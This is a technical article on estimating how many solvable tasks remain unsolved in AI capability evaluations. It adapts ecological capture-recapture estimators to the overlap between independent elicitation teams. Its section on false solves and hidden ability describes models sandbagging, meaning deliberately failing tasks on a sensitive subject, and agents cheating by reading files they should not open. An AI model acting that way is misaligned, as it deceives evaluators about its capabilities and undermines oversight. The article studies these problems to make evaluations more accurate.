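# Estimating how many solvable tasks remain unsolved from the overlap between AI elicitation teams

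## Why the overlap between teams carries information

Capture-recapture methods estimate the size of a population that nobody can count in full. An ecologist traps animals on several occasions and records how often the same animals reappear. The more often they reappear, the fewer animals have probably escaped the traps altogether. The same reasoning applies to anything that separate searches can find, such as butterfly species or software defects. In AI evaluation, the searches are attempts to get a model to solve tasks from a list, and the aim is to estimate how many of the still unsolved tasks the model could solve.

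A model's results vary with the wording of the prompt, the tools it may use, the scaffold (the surrounding program that passes it information and carries out its commands), any fine-tuning, and the number of attempts it gets. *Elicitation* is the work of adjusting these to get the model's best possible performance on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses the term for everything from careful prompts to external tools. One reason it gives for doing this work is to help evaluators avoid underestimating what models can do.

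An *elicitation team* is a group that tries, independently of other groups, to make a model solve the tasks on a shared list. Each team corresponds to one trapping session and each task to one animal. The results form a *solve matrix*, a table with one row per task and one column per team, holding 1 where the team solved the task and 0 where it did not. If a row is all zeros, the task may be out of reach for any team of this kind at the given budget, or it may be solvable and the teams happened to miss it. The *headroom* is the number of tasks that are solvable but still unsolved. Estimating it means estimating how many rows of zeros are solvable tasks, using only the pattern in the other rows. The headroom cannot exceed the number of rows of zeros, whereas an ecologist has no list of the animals in the forest and so has no such upper limit.

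### One team's score is a lower bound

A team's success on a task shows that the model can solve it, but a failure shows only that one team, with its own prompts and tools, did not get the model to solve it. The gap between what a team gets from a model and what the model can do has sometimes been very large. Petrov and Volkov (2025) recall two cases from the early years of AI hacking tests in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

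InterCode-CTF is a benchmark of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. An agent solves each exercise by finding and submitting a hidden string of text called the flag. Early work reported success rates of up to 40%. After five weeks of elicitation, a team at Palisade Research reached 92%.

Elicitation doesn't explain all of that rise. Petrov and Volkov attribute the 40% to GPT-4o, but *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 92%, attributes it to the older GPT-4. The Palisade team had also cut the list to 85 tasks, mostly because the discarded ones needed internet resources that were no longer available. A fairer comparison holds the model and the list fixed. With an agent design close to the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the improved design, it solved 79 in five attempts.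 The improvements were ordinary. The team installed the tools that the model kept trying to use, allowed 30 turns per attempt instead of 10, and had the model write out a plan and its reasoning before acting. So GPT-4o could solve at least 36 tasks that it had failed to solve in ten attempts with the weaker design.

The other case is CyberSecEval 2, a suite of security tests from Meta. In its buffer-overflow exercises, the model must write an input that overruns a program's memory and makes the program print a score it could not normally produce. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5% in Meta's paper, with partial credit for partial solutions. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, objected that the test was unrealistically hard because the model was given a source file and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They gave the same model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a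 debugger, and it averaged 71% in one attempt and 100% in ten. Extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement, since twenty attempts with the original prompt raised the average only to 20%. Small details of the set-up also mattered. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, adding one sentence explaining that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the twenty-attempt score from 26% to as much as 72%.

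Both cases are dated, since the models have long had successors and Turtayev and colleagues declared InterCode-CTF saturated in December 2024. They still illustrate a problem that does not depend on the generation of model, because in each case the first team could not tell from its own results how far short they fell.

Repeated runs of the same set-up do not give a useful upper bound on the share of problems a model can ever solve. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) finds that they give an informative lower bound, but that the upper bound stays close to 100% whenever some problems remain unsolved, because each of those may still have a small chance of success on every run. Larger budgets have a similar limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger token budgets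 and repeated submissions but used only one scaffold, and it presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

### What a second team adds

A second team's results can help estimate how many solvable tasks the first team missed, which the first team's results alone cannot show. Suppose two teams each solve 30 tasks from a list of 100, and 27 of those tasks are the same. The first team has then solved 90% of the tasks the second team solved. If the second team's solved tasks are a fair sample of all solvable tasks, the first team has also solved about 90% of all solvable tasks. The two teams have solved 33 tasks between them, so almost no solvable tasks seem to remain unsolved.

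If the teams instead have only 10 solved tasks in common, the first team has solved a third of the second team's 30. Its own 30 solves then look like a third of all solvable tasks, which would put the total at about 90. The teams have solved 50 of those between them, leaving a headroom of about 40. Each team scores 30 out of 100 in both scenarios.

This is why published totals are not enough. Turtayev and colleagues list four groups' results on InterCode-CTF: 24 of 81 tasks, 40 of 100, 72 of 100 and their own 81 of 85, the last with a stronger model doing the planning. From these totals a reader cannot work out whether the weaker groups solved a subset of what the stronger ones solved or a partly different set. (The groups also used different models and different versions of the list, which would spoil the comparison anyway.)

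The estimate depends mostly on the assumption of a fair sample, which can fail badly. Two teams that miss the same kinds of tasks can agree as closely as two teams that have solved every solvable task. For example, if both use a scaffold that cannot open images, neither will solve a task that depends on one. Their results can then overlap almost perfectly even though many solvable tasks remain unsolved.

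Petrov and Volkov describe such a case at Cyber Apocalypse, a hacking competition with 62 challenges held in March 2025. Palisade entered three agents, which solved 5, 3 and 2 challenges. Petrov and Volkov attribute the low scores to a scaffold that Palisade had not designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. CAI, another team's agent, solved 20. If the three Palisade agents had been the only entrants, comparing their results could not have revealed how many challenges a better-equipped agent could solve.

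Specialisation causes the opposite error. If one team knows cryptography and another knows web attacks, they will have few solves in common even if together they have solved nearly every solvable task, and the estimate of how many remain unsolved will be too high. Overlap is therefore evidence about the number remaining only when combined with an assumption about how the teams came to solve the tasks they did.

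### From plaice to software defects

The two-sample method comes from the study of wild animals. In 1896 the Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used marked fish to estimate the size of a plaice population, reasoning that the share of marked fish in a later catch should match their share in the sea. In 1930 Frederick Lincoln applied the same idea to North American ducks, treating the ducks that hunters shot as the second sample and counting the marked ones from the leg bands hunters returned. The two-team example above uses the resulting Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

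In the early 1940s, Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher estimated 75, using only the number of species that Corbet had caught once (118), twice (74), three times (44) and so on. The species caught only a few times provided the information about those not caught at all. In a solve matrix, the tasks that only one or two teams solved provide the same kind of information about the solvable tasks that no team solved.

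In 1953, I. J. Good published a method now named after him and Alan Turing. Fisher had estimated a count, but this method estimates the probability that the next animal belongs to a species nobody has seen. That probability can be tiny even when many species remain unseen, provided each is rare enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and develops a variant for deciding when testers may stop looking for new kinds of failure in an AI system.

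In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct, and Efron and Thisted concluded that he probably knew more than twice as many words as he used. Earlier formulas become erratic when the hypothetical new sample is larger than the existing one, and they showed how to extrapolate further. Anne Chao's 1984 estimator, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) places in the same lineage, gives only a lower bound on the number of species missing from the sample.

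Software engineers began using the two-sample method in the early 1990s. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to inspections. Several people separately read the same document or code and list the defects they find, and engineers use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many defects everyone missed. Of these uses, inspection is the most like elicitation, because the searchers are people with different skills and habits, and what they search does not change from one search to the next.

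Statisticians are still working on the unseen-species problem. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proposes new estimators and finds that one of them performs well, though not best in every comparison. In one case the fit was poor, apparently because the data severely violated exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations doesn't matter.

### The nearest relatives in AI research

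No published study appears to have applied these estimators to a solve matrix filled in by several elicitation teams, so this application adapts methods from other fields. Several works on AI come close, and their difficulties are instructive.

*Context Engineering* applies the two-sample method to reviews of work people produced with AI tools. In its example, one review found no defects and another found 12. A version of the formula that works with zero overlap estimated a total of 12, which would mean that none remained undetected. The data hardly support that conclusion, because a review that finds nothing can't show how much the other one missed.

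*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a Good-Turing-type estimator to estimate the knowledge that a single model holds but has not yet produced in its answers. The paper reports that the plain Good-Turing estimator is unbiased but has extremely high variance, and it uses a smoothed version instead.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) come closer to elicitation in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They run independent searches for short prompt fragments that improve a model's performance, and use the overlap between the searches to estimate how many useful fragments remain undiscovered. They are counting fragments rather than tasks, and they state that the estimate covers fragments their own sampling process has yet to draw, not those that no process could find. The same restriction applies to teams. An estimate from five teams that all write prompts cannot be used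 to predict what a sixth could do by fine-tuning the model.

The most closely related work is *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026), which studies AI agents that select items for a human expert to judge. In its hypothetical example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of the 200. Of the accepted papers, 90 were nominated by only one reviewer. From this small overlap, Chang and Zhang calculate that the reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers, assuming that one reviewer's nominating a paper does not make another less likely to nominate it. The reviewers therefore found at most 44% of the acceptable papers.

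The other end of the range is 13%, which would be the figure if all 800 rejected papers were acceptable. The overlap can't raise it, because papers that no reviewer can recognise as good are compatible with any pattern of agreement on the others. Chang and Zhang's remedy is to have an expert judge a random sample of the rejected papers. Elicitation has no direct equivalent, because the only way to show conclusively that a model can solve an unsolved task is to get the model to solve it.

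## Deciding what counts as a solvable task and recording who solved what

Because an evaluator has the full task list, which an ecologist lacks, the number of unsolved tasks is known once the teams have finished. The unknown is how those tasks divide. Take again the two teams that each solve 30 tasks out of 100 and have 10 solves in common. They leave 50 tasks unsolved, and the overlap suggests that they merely happened to miss about 40 of them. The other ten or so need a different explanation. (Ecologists have a closer parallel when they survey a fixed list of ponds for one species of frog, since a pond without a sighting may still have frogs, and they use a site-occupancy model for such data.)

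### Four kinds of unsolved task

If no team solved a task, the teams may have *missed* it, meaning that more teams of the same kind, with the same budget, would eventually solve it. The task may be *method-bound*, meaning that the model could solve it, but only with a method that no team uses. It may be *beyond the model*, so that no method would work. Or it may be *broken*, meaning that an error in the task or its scoring makes even correct solutions fail.

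The headroom consists of the missed tasks, which are the only unsolved tasks that the overlap between teams helps to count. The two-team estimate of the solvable total is the product of the two scores divided by the number of tasks that both teams solved, or 30 × 30 / 10 = 90. Every team fails method-bound tasks, tasks beyond the model and broken tasks that reject every solution, so these tasks don't change the scores or the overlap. If the evaluator added 100 impossible tasks to the list, the estimate would still be 90. Estimators for several teams start from the number of tasks that exactly one team solved, exactly two teams solved and so on, and impossible tasks don't change those numbers either.

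Subtracting the estimate of 40 from the 50 tasks leaves 10 that are method-bound, beyond the model or broken. Any error in the estimate carries over to this number. Telling the three kinds apart requires outside evidence. If a person solves a task, it is not broken, and if a new method succeeds, the task was method-bound. Failures alone never show that a task is beyond the model, because an untried method might still work.

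This matters to anyone who uses the estimate to judge risk, because an attacker can use a method that none of the teams tried. Method-bound tasks are therefore as worrying as missed ones, and there could be any number of them even when the headroom is small.

### A budget and a probability floor

"Sooner or later" is too vague to define a solvable task, because a language model's output is partly random and the model may have a tiny chance of solving almost any task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. The average of this chance over all tasks is pass@k, the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

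Whether a task is solvable can depend on how many attempts a team is allowed. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has a one-half chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success per attempt is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A team that makes 10 attempts has about a 1% chance of solving the task. With 100 attempts the chance is 9%, with 710 it is 50%, and with 10,000 the team is almost certain to succeed.

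Whether a task counts as solvable also depends on the elicitation method. For a task with ten independent steps, better prompts that raise the chance of success per step from 50% to 90% raise the chance per attempt from 0.1% to 35%. Even at 50% per step, a scaffold that can check each step and repeat only the failed ones finishes the task in about 20 single-step tries on average.

A budget is not enough to define a solvable task, because at any budget some tasks will have a 1% chance of being solved, others 0.1%, and so on. The evaluator also needs a probability floor. For example, a task could count as solvable if a single team has at least a 5% chance of solving it within the budget. Under that rule, the ten-step task is unsolvable for teams that make 10 attempts and solvable for teams that make 53 or more. The 5% figure is a convention, and a lower floor gives a larger solvable total that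 is harder to observe. Even on a task right at the 5% floor, five independent teams would all fail 77% of the time.

The estimators do not enforce the floor. Suppose a list contains 100 of these ten-step tasks and each of five teams attempts every task ten times. Together, the teams can expect about five lucky solves, nearly always on different tasks. Each task solved this way becomes a *singleton*, a task that exactly one team solved, and looks the same in the solve matrix as any other singleton.

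Leaving out the floor can produce misleading results, as Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues show in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025). On one set of probability problems, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. The whole set had only 30 distinct correct answers. A program guessing at random among those 30 would get a given problem right within 100 attempts about 97% of the time.

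Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ per attempt. The floor τ applies to each attempt instead of each team. Qwen's share, averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem, was 15% with a floor of 0.2 and 1% with a floor of 0.8. Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all possible floors. The weights form a distribution with mean 1/(k + 1), so allowing k attempts is like setting an imprecise floor of roughly one in k.

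The number of attempts allowed can also change which of two methods solves more tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports results at budgets from 1 to 256 attempts because further training can raise a model's one-attempt score while shrinking the set of problems it can solve in 256. A team that fine-tunes the model might therefore solve more tasks than a team that only writes prompts when both get one attempt, but fewer when both get 256.

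### The 51 puzzles that nobody solved in 2020

The history of ARC-AGI-1 shows how strongly the number of solvable tasks depends on the methods being used. The benchmark is a collection of puzzles that François Chollet released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Its competitions use a private set of 100 puzzles, which has not changed since 2019.

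In the first competition, held in 2020 on the data-science platform Kaggle, the best entry scored 20%. A later analysis of all the entries found that the teams had together solved 49% of the private set, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024* (2025). All of these teams used some form of brute-force program search, which tries combinations of ready-made operations until one reproduces the example pairs. Two people who tested the private set had solved all 100 puzzles between them, so the other 51 were also solvable.

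An evaluator with the 2020 solve matrix could have estimated how many of the 51 unsolved puzzles further program-search teams would solve on Kaggle's limited hardware, but the estimate would not have covered later methods. In 2024 a team called MindsAI reached 55.5% on the same 100 puzzles with test-time training, which fine-tunes a language model on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. By the end of that year a large ensemble of Kaggle entries could score 81%, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the competition. Since the 2020 teams had solved 49 puzzles, the ensemble must have solved at least about 32 that none of them had.

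The new methods also solved different puzzles. Chollet and colleagues write that program search and direct prediction of the answer grid "were able to solve significantly distinct sets of tasks". The best entries that used only one of the two approaches scored around 40%, and all the top entries in 2024 combined them. The overlap in what program-search teams solved in 2020 could not have shown how many puzzles direct prediction would add, even if many more of those teams had entered.

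These gains mix new methods with new models. Ryan Greenblatt's entry can be compared with a direct prompt to the same model, GPT-4o. The direct prompt scored 5% on the Semi-Private set, a separate collection of 100 puzzles for testing commercial models. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle, kept those that worked on the examples, and scored 43%. If a group of teams had only written direct prompts, most of the difference would have been method-bound.

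Compute budget also played a part, though, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the method. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a score describes an approach at a given compute budget, and they estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the Semi-Private set with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize claims in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that brute-force search could solve ARC-AGI with unlimited computing power. If so, all 51 puzzles left unsolved in 2020 count as missed under an unlimited budget, though many may count as method-bound under Kaggle's.

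By November 2026, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models shared the top verified score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Verified scores come from the Semi-Private set, so they do not directly show how many of the 51 private puzzles these models would solve. The Semi-Private puzzles do not seem easier, at least for program search, since the winning program from 2020 scored 17% on them and 20% on the private ones. But they are more exposed, because ARC Prize sends them to the model companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep the data, though ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time.

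### Broken tasks

Tasks that come from real software projects are harder to keep free of errors than puzzles written for a test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks drawn from bug reports and other issues in open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue and the code but not the tests its change must pass. OpenAI created the list in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove the faulty ones.

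Many faulty tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, code could pass one task only if it contained a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

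The audit covered only tasks that o3 found difficult, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole list. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the list, and this share is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

A broken task that nobody solves does not change the estimated total, but it lowers the maximum possible headroom. If 50 tasks are unsolved and 15 of those are broken, at most 35 are solvable tasks that the teams missed. Overly strict tests cause a subtler problem because a model can sometimes pass them by luck, for example by happening to choose the required name `get_annotation`. The task then has a small solve probability that reflects luck with names instead of programming skill, and a single success makes it a singleton.

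Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which OpenAI describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the list, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so that incomplete solutions could pass. The best score on the list had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the list must consist of broken tasks that the model passed. An audit that looks only at failures will not find these. (Coding is not a special case, as the errors in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath show.)

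### False solves and hidden ability

Lenient tests and lucky guesses can cause *false solves*, which are entries of 1 in the solve matrix for tasks the model did not really do. One entrant in the AI vs. Humans hacking competition that Petrov and Volkov organised had to adjust the prompts to stop the model from guessing the flag from the meaning of the surrounding words. An agent may also cheat, for instance by finding the answer in a file it should not have opened, or the answers may have leaked into the model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter called `edit_only` from the project's release notes, which the hidden tests required but the task description did not.

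False solves that occur separately in each team inflate the estimate. In the earlier example, two teams had 30 solves each and 10 in common. If each team also records three false solves, all on different tasks, the scores rise to 33 while the overlap stays at 10, so the estimated total rises from 90 to 109. The teams now appear to have solved 56 tasks, and the estimated headroom rises from 40 to 53. The error is obvious here because the estimated total exceeds the 100 tasks on the list, but it would go unnoticed on a longer list.

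Leaked answers can have this effect when only one team's prompts elicit the memorised answer, or when only one team's agent can search the web. But all the teams use the same model, so they may well benefit from the same leaks, which would cause an error in the opposite direction. If both teams have the same six false solves, each has 36 recorded solves and the overlap is 16. The estimated total is then 36 × 36 / 16 = 81, and the headroom falls to 25.

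The opposite problem is sandbagging, where a model can do a task but deliberately fails it. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but always fails 30 of those on purpose because they concern a sensitive subject. Of the other 30 solvable tasks, one team solves 25 and another solves 24, including 20 that both solve. The solvable total estimated from their overlap is 25 × 24 / 20 = 30. Together the teams have solved 29 tasks, so the estimated headroom is one task, although the model could solve 31 more.

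The 30 tasks that the model fails on purpose are method-bound. A team that found a way to remove the behaviour, perhaps by fine-tuning, might solve them. Until then, every team fails all 30, and adding more teams of the same kind only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Random underperformance would do less harm. If the model deliberately failed a third of its attempts regardless of the task, the teams would solve fewer tasks and overlap less, so the estimated headroom would rise, as it should.

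### Keeping the record

Most of these errors are easier to prevent than to correct afterwards. Before the teams start, the evaluator should fix the exact model version, the budget and the task list. A model's name is not enough to identify the version, since the o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 differed from the one OpenAI released the following April. If teams may fine-tune, they should all start from the same weights, and the fine-tuning counts as part of their method.

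The budget should cover attempts, computing costs and working hours, because teams can differ greatly in all of them. In ARC Prize's 2024 competitions, entries on one leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 and entries on the other about $10. At AI vs. Humans, a team called CAI spent about 500 hours developing its agent, while another entrant, Imperturbable, spent 17. Both solved 19 of the 20 challenges, but the challenges were too easy to show whether the extra hours helped.

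Fixing the list requires first auditing it, including the tasks that earlier models passed, and limiting what the teams learn about it. By the end of 2024, participants had received about 10,000 scores on ARC-AGI-1's private set, and Chollet and colleagues warn that each score can reveal a little about the hidden puzzles.

Teams should log every attempt as they work, not only their solves, so that the evaluator can compare teams at the same number of attempts. If a team made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate of its chance of solving the task in a smaller number of attempts k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimated chance of solving the task in 5 attempts is 45%. The formula assumes that the attempts were independent, so teams should also record when they used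 one attempt to improve the next.

A published table of passes and failures is a good start but not a full record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's result on each task at two reasoning-effort settings, which makes a solve matrix with two columns. Of 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model failed 3 at both settings and 11 at only one. But both columns come from one model with one test set-up, so they don't represent two elicitation teams.

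A zero in the record should mean that the team made a real attempt and failed. Tasks that a team never tried and tasks that it could not try each need their own mark. If a team runs out of time before reaching the last tasks on a randomly ordered list, the analysis can leave those tasks out as missing data. If it skips tasks because they look hard, leaving them out would make the team seem better than it is. A task that a team could not try shows a gap in its method. Palisade's agents at Cyber Apocalypse were not built to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the 62 challenges required. Recording zeros for those challenges would have hidden that three agents from one organisation shared a single fault.

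After the teams finish, someone should check every singleton by hand, reading the transcript to see whether the answer follows from the work and rerunning the attempt if possible. Singletons weigh heavily in the estimate, and when teams guess luckily or cheat independently of one another, the resulting false solves are mostly singletons. The checker should keep a rare success in the matrix if the work behind it is sound, change a false solve to a zero, and remove a broken task from the list for all teams.

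This work could follow the model of OpenAI's second audit, in which five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, formed their own judgement before looking at the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further investigation. The checker should also examine a sample of the tasks that many teams solved, because leaked answers can lead several teams to solve the same task.

The teams must not share solutions, prompts or hints until the close. Suppose the two teams with 30 solves each and 10 in common do share them, and each learns to solve five of the tasks that only the other had solved. Together they have still solved the same 50 tasks, but each team now has 35 solves and the overlap is 20. The estimated total therefore drops from 90 to 61, and the headroom from 40 to 11.

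## Estimating the solvable total from two teams and from several

Once the evaluator has checked the solve matrix, estimating the solvable total takes a few lines of arithmetic. But the standard estimators can produce quite different totals from the same matrix, as an invented example shows.

Five elicitation teams attempt a list of 100 tasks. Four solve 27 tasks each and the fifth solves 26. The table sorts the tasks by how many teams solved them.

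| Teams that solved the task | None | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 58 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

Between them the teams have solved 42 tasks, so the headroom is at most 58.

### Two teams

Suppose the evaluator has results from only two of the teams. Each solved 27 tasks, and 20 of those are the same.

A team that scores 27 may have solved all of 27 solvable tasks or half of 54, and the score alone fits both cases equally well. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) make the same point in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* about a single inspector looking for defects in manufactured items.

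The second team's results break the tie if, as before, its solves are a fair sample of all solvable tasks. With n1 and n2 for the two scores and N for the solvable total, that assumption gives:

overlap / n2 = n1 / N

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

N = n1 × n2 / overlap

In the example this is 27 × 27 / 20 = 36.45, or about 36 solvable tasks.

The same answer follows from the teams' chances of success. Suppose the first team solves each of the N solvable tasks with probability p1 and the second does so independently with probability p2. On average, both teams solve N × p1 × p2 tasks, only the first solves N × p1 × (1 − p2), only the second solves N × (1 − p1) × p2, and both miss N × (1 − p1) × (1 − p2). Multiplying the two "only" numbers and dividing by the "both" number gives the number that both miss. In the example, each team solved 7 tasks that the other did not,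 so both missed an estimated 7 × 7 / 20 = 2.45 tasks. Adding the 34 tasks the teams solved between them gives 36.45 again.

Gadrich and Katriel also give a method that doesn't need the overlap, for cases where two inspectors have each examined many items. If both inspectors find more defects in the same items, those items probably contain more defects, so the method estimates the average number per item from how strongly the two inspectors' counts rise and fall together. This is weaker than using the overlap. In simulations with 100 items, an average of 10 defects per item and inspectors who caught 40% and 70% of them, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5. The method also requires every item to have the same expected number of defects, which makes it poorly suited to published scores by category, even when teams have not released their results task by task. Some categories are easier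 than others for every team, and that alone would make two teams' scores rise and fall together.

### Chapman's correction

With small samples, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is too high on average. The overlap is the divisor, so losing two or three shared tasks by chance raises the estimate by more than gaining the same number lowers it. With no shared tasks, the estimate is infinite. D. G. Chapman's correction of 1951 removes most of this bias:

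N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1

According to the ecology textbook *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* (2021), the corrected estimate is unbiased if the two scores add up to more than the true total, and nearly unbiased if the overlap is above seven. For the two teams, the corrected estimate is 28 × 28 / 21 − 1 = 36.3, almost the same as the uncorrected one.

The usual standard error for Chapman's estimate is the square root of

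(n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) × (n1 − overlap) × (n2 − overlap) / ((overlap + 1)² × (overlap + 2))

In the example, the standard error is the square root of 3.96, or 2.0. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 32 to 40. The interval is narrow because each team solved about three-quarters of the tasks the other solved. When teams' solves overlap less, the estimate is much less certain. For the earlier pair of teams with 30 solves each and 10 in common, Chapman's estimate is 86 with a standard error of 16. The interval is then 54 to 118, and its upper limit is more than the total number of tasks in a 100-task list.

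A simulation in the same textbook shows how much sample size matters. The true population was 1,000 animals, 400 of them marked. When the second sample had 50 animals, about 20 of them marked, nearly all of the 500 simulated estimates fell between 705 and 1,570. When it had 400 animals, nearly all fell between 910 and 1,105.

The two teams' results therefore give an estimate of about 36 solvable tasks, with 40 at the upper end of the interval, yet the five teams have already solved 42. The first two teams solved 34 tasks, so the estimate implied that two or three solvable tasks remained, but the other three teams then solved eight more. The average overlap across all ten pairs of teams is 19.4, which gives an estimate of about 37, so the evaluator's pair was not unusual.

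### What the two-team estimate assumes

The Lincoln-Petersen estimator assumes a fixed list of tasks, correct records, independent teams, and at least one team for which all solvable tasks are equally difficult. If an estimate is below the number of tasks already solved, either an assumption is false or the error is due to very bad luck.

Ecologists struggle to meet even the first two conditions. Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, require that no animals are born, die, arrive or leave during the study, and that none lose their marks. Tasks don't do these things, but the nearest equivalent to an animal arriving would be a model update halfway through, which could make new tasks solvable for the second team only. The equivalent of a lost mark is a task that both teams solved but one forgot to log, which lowers the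 overlap and usually raises the estimate.

Independence means that the first team's success on a task does not change the second team's chance of solving it. Shared hints break this condition and make the estimate too low.

Solvable tasks need to be equally difficult for only one of the teams. Suppose the first team has the same chance p1 of solving every solvable task, while the second finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. The first team is still expected to solve the same share, p1, of the second team's solved tasks as of all solvable tasks, so the estimate is right on average. Difficulty can even vary for both teams, provided the variation is unrelated. *A Regression Method for Mark-Recapture Estimation of Population Size with Unequal Catchability* (1970) notes that ecologists can avoid the bias by using statistically independent procedures to mark and to recapture the animals.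 For elicitation, the tasks one team finds hard would have to be no harder than average for the other. Two teams working with the same model are unlikely to meet that condition.

Results from only two teams can't show which condition has failed, because the calculation will fit almost any such results perfectly. It has three unknowns (the solvable total and each team's chance of success), and the results provide three numbers (20 shared solves, 7 by one team alone and 7 by the other).

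### Several teams and equally difficult tasks

Five teams provide enough data to test some of these assumptions. In *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018) sort the models for several searchers by whether they assume that all bugs are equally easy to find and whether they assume that all testers are equally skilled. They were estimating how many bugs remained in mobile apps that many outside testers had tried, from data in the same form as a solve matrix.

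In the simplest model, every team has the same chance p of solving every solvable task. Otis and colleagues compare this to drawing marbles of equal size from a cylinder, painting the white ones black and putting them all back. They simulated five draws from 100 marbles, each with a 50% chance of coming out in any draw. The draws produced 98 distinct marbles, or 238 counting repeats, and the model's estimate of the number in the cylinder was 102.

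For the invented example, the model's only inputs are the 42 different tasks solved and the 134 solves in all. If there are N solvable tasks, the average solve probability is p = 134 / (5N), and the expected number of tasks solved at least once is N × (1 − (1 − p)^5). Setting that equal to 42 gives N = 42.3 and p = 63%. At that solve probability, there is less than a 1% chance that all five teams miss a given task. The estimated headroom is therefore 0.3 tasks, which rounds to zero. Letting the teams differ in skill would barely change the estimate, since their scores are nearly identical.

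The results don't fit this model, however. If each team had a 63% chance of solving each of 42 tasks, only about 2 tasks would be solved by exactly one team and about 4 by five teams, but there were actually 10 of each. Otis and colleagues consider the model's assumptions unrealistic in most studies and think it is most useful as a baseline for testing other models.

### Chao's estimator

Anne Chao's method allows tasks to differ in difficulty and uses only the singletons and doubletons to estimate how many solvable tasks remain. It works from the odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p). For m teams with the same independent chance p of solving a task, two relations always hold:

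chance that exactly one team solves it = m × odds × chance that none does

chance that exactly two teams solve it = (m − 1) / 2 × odds × chance that exactly one does

The example has five teams, 10 singletons and 4 doubletons. Since (m − 1) / 2 is 2, the second relation gives 4 = 2 × odds × 10, so the odds are 0.2. If the tasks that nobody solved have the same odds, the first relation gives 10 = 5 × 0.2 × headroom, so the headroom is 10.

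Odds of 0.2 mean a solve probability of one in six. With about 25 tasks of that difficulty, on average no team would solve 10, one team would solve 10 and two teams would solve 4. These numbers match the estimate and the observed counts.

Writing S for the number of tasks solved at least once, Q1 for the singletons and Q2 for the doubletons, the two relations combine into

N = S + ((m − 1) / m) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

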